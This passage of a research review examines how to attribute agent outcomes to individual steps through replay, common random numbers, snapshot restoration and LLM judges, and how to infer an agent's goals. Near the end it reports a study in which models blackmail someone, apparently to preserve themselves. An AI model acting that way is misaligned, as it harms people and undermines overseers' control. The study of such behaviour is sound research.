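*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examined the problem of repeated steps using an artificial chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first three are coin flips. Step 2 represents a retrieval, in which an agent looks something up. Step 4 represents a tool call that copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, so steps 1 and 3 do not affect it. In the run that Mahale analyzed, the retrieval, the tool call, and the outcome were all 1.

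| Step | Total effect, later steps drawn again | Total effect, later steps reuse the recorded random draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the agent repeats step 1, it also flips the coin for the retrieval again, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. The irrelevant step therefore has the same effect as the decisive one. Mahale proved that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no cutoff on effect size can separate the steps.

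Mahale fixes this by reusing the recorded run's random draws for all later steps, a simulation technique called common random numbers. Later steps then change only if the new action affects them, so the irrelevant steps have an effect of exactly zero. On 60 random runs of the chain, Shah's rule always selected the tool call, while the retrieval had the largest effect under common random numbers in 52. Mahale doesn't count this against Shah's rule, because the rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while common random numbers are used to find the action that made the difference.

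A step whose total effect is exactly zero may still have influenced the outcome. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. If the tool call reuses the same random draw on replay, it also reverses any new retrieval, so the two always average 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is then exactly zero, although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. This is another failure of faithfulness, because two causal paths cancel.

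In Mahale's chain, the two paths cancel only when they have equal weight. When Mahale simulated other weights, including 0.4 and 0.6, the exact zeros disappeared. In a control loop, cancellation doesn't depend on such a coincidence, as Kennaway's controller showed. So when an agent controls well, any step that disturbs what it controls normally has a total effect near zero.

Mahale had planned to rank steps by the share of their total effect that comes from later steps, calculated as (total effect − direct effect) / total effect. This share makes no sense when the direct effect is larger than the total effect or has the opposite sign, so Mahale now leaves such steps out and reports how many there were. This can happen when a retrieval supports approving an application but also prompts a later check to raise a flag.

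This rule would exclude the overspending, but the discarded ratio is −9.68/0.32, or about −30, which is the loop gain with its sign reversed. A researcher looking for goals should therefore start with the steps the rule excludes.

Redrawing also misses the importance of a choice that the model would make the same way every time, because drawing again changes nothing and the measured effect is zero. Mahale recommends reporting how often each action changes when redrawn, so that readers can recognize these uninformative zeros. An agent that always follows its budget would produce them at every step where it checks the budget. Redrawing gives no credit to a goal that never varies, for the same reason that Shapley values give it none.

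Direct effects are harder to measure for agents than for artificial chains, because freezing later steps can create a run the agent would never have produced. In Mahale's chain, when the new retrieval differs from the old one, the frozen tool call matches the call the chain would have made in only one case out of ten. An agent with a gain of 30 would almost never ignore an extra 10 dollars, so the frozen run gives information about the prices but not about how the agent behaves.

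Reusing random draws is also difficult once two runs diverge, because the model then assigns different probabilities to the next word. Mahale calculated how often two runs would still choose the same word when 18 percent of the probability had shifted. The best possible method gives 82 percent agreement, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Reusing the same random number gave between 0.4 and 63 percent agreement, depending on the vocabulary and on how concentrated the probabilities were. Mahale specified an experiment on a live agent in detail but did not run it, because no suitable system was available.

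### Putting the agent's world back

Replay also requires restoring the environment as it was. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this on a benchmark where tools fail at random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots that matched exactly and continued each one with a scripted policy instead of a language model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

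The snapshots did not record how far the random-number generator had advanced. All copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the generator's position, every restored run matched the original.

The final results never differed, because the scripted policy could retry its calls. A researcher who recorded only how each run ended would have thought the replay was accurate. In this small case, as in the tracking experiments, success at the task did not show what had happened along the way.

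### Reading the log instead

Most attempts to find the cause of a failure use a language model, called a judge, to read the finished log and name the step responsible, without replaying the run. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests judges on failures of multi-agent systems. According to Shah, the best judge at the time found the right step in about 14 percent of cases.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReCast* that scores have since risen. The *ReCast* classifier is trained on a language model's activations as the model reads the logs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, served as a judge without special training.

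| Method | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, handcrafted | Who&When Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

Jin and colleagues define the cause of a failure as the earliest step whose correction would lead to success if the agent then carried on. This definition concerns the total effect of the correction, but a judge that reads one log has information only about the run that happened.

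The high scores in the last column should be read with caution. *Who&When Pro* is a larger benchmark of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the injection leaves traces. In two of the agent systems, a simple classifier that looked at each step in isolation picked the injected error in 95 to 100 percent of runs.

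In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on such runs scored almost 100 percent, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training scored 56 to 59 percent and lost at most 9 points. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so it is unknown how much of its 91 percent comes from such traces.

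Many failures have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed the database changes made by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In most of the others, the agent failed because it stopped correcting, either by ending its work or by handing the customer to a person, while success was still possible. By convention, these failures are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time on this data.

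*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with replay on agents that had to find which files in a program needed changing. The main judge, reading whole logs, blamed a step that opened or revealed one of the right files in 90 percent of cases, although only 41 percent of all steps did so. When the same judge could see the steps after the one being scored, it placed the blame later in 59 of 70 logs than when those steps were hidden, on average by about half the length of the run. Two other judge models, tested on 23 of the logs, showed the same shift, but only one clearly favored steps that opened or revealed the right files.

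Replay, however, did not provide a reliable standard for checking the judges. The researchers ran 1,901 continuations from points along the recorded runs and estimated the effects of 190 steps. About 5 percent of the effects looked significant, as expected from chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The variation in results depended mainly on the task and hardly on the step. He and colleagues conclude that such judges measure relevance rather than demonstrated causal contribution, although the models differ in the cues they rely on.

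Agents that correct their mistakes would also produce small total effects, since an agent that opens the wrong file first can still find the right one. But the study had only eight continuations per starting point, and in half the segments the results did not vary at all, so we can't tell from it whether the agents corrected their mistakes or the measurement was too insensitive. The researchers could test for correction by deliberately misleading an agent, for example by sending it to the wrong folder, and measuring how often it recovers.

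### Using replay to look for goals

The gap between direct and total effects can serve as a test for the controlled variable. The table compares the loop equations' predictions for the office agent with a run that would have ended exactly on the original budget.

| What the researcher changes | Result with later steps frozen | Result with the agent free to respond |
|---|---|---|
| An early order costs 10 dollars more | 10 dollars over | 0.32 over |
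| An early order costs 10 dollars more, but the agent's records omit the extra cost | 10 dollars over | 10 dollars over |
| The instructions raise the budget by 10 dollars | 0 | 9.68 over |

The second row is like covering Powers's cursor with cardboard. Once the agent can't see the extra cost, it stops compensating. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about a related mistake, editing the agent's history without changing the world to match. Someone who erased the overspending from the log to measure its effect would get 10 dollars and might think that the agent exercised no control.

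In the third row, a change to the goal has no direct effect but a nearly full total effect, which is the reverse of the pattern for a disturbance. A false record that understated the spending by 10 dollars would produce the same pattern as the goal change, so the researcher would still have to rule out a perception error.

Real agents correct much less than this imaginary one. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in the logs of agents that operated desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered without help from 725 of these errors, including 55 percent of those on desktop tasks and 33 percent of those on web tasks. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed a step later and reopened the airline's site. If all errors were equally serious, recovering from half of them would leave about half of the disturbance,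 as a loop gain of 1 does. The behavioral illusion is weak at that gain.

Other agents recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from 19 percent of its faulty steps. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one of a model's weights. In the runs where this led to malformed tool calls, the agents still completed the task 3 to 26 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some noticed that their change hadn't happened and tried again. But the fault remained in the weights throughout the run, so it impaired the correction as well as the original action.

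*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes current agents as open-loop because they find useful information that researchers have planted but don't use it. An agent could ignore planted information and still correct its errors, but the finding is a reason not to assume that agents have a high gain.

Recovery from an error doesn't show which quantity an agent controls. An agent that retries a failed call may be trying to get the customer a refund, or only to make a call that returns no error. To find out which, researchers would need to disturb each quantity separately, as Powers did with his four cursors.

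The nearest existing experiment concerns a model's written reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where they blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. They replaced a sentence in the reasoning, let the model continue, and counted how many replacements it took before the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four replacements, and removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Plans influenced the decision more, and the most critical ones were hard to remove. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models were justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

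When an idea keeps coming back after researchers remove it, the model may be controlling it, or the prompt may keep suggesting it. The researchers could tell these apart by checking whether the idea becomes more likely after removal than it was before. If training has built a goal into the weights, removing a sentence about the goal leaves the goal in place, so the ease of removing sentences about self-preservation is weak evidence that the model doesn't have that goal.

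Tools made for explaining failures also analyze the wrong runs for evidence of goals. They examine failed runs, which contain the deviations the agent didn't correct, and miss the many it may have corrected in successful runs. *Who&When Pro* includes only failures, so it would leave out any run in which the agent recovered from its injected error. Pass/fail scoring also hides correction, since a run that ends 32 cents over budget and one that ends exactly on budget might both pass.

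Mocked tools, which Shah used for the demonstrations, can break the feedback loop without anyone noticing. If a mock plays back the recorded total whatever the agent orders, an agent that cancels an order will see no change in its spending and may go on canceling, much as the eye's lens keeps adjusting to a blur it can't reduce. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that freezes the user's side of the loop. It changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's original messages, so the user can't object to the new reply. To measure how well an agent controls something, a researcher needs an environment that responds to the agent's actions.
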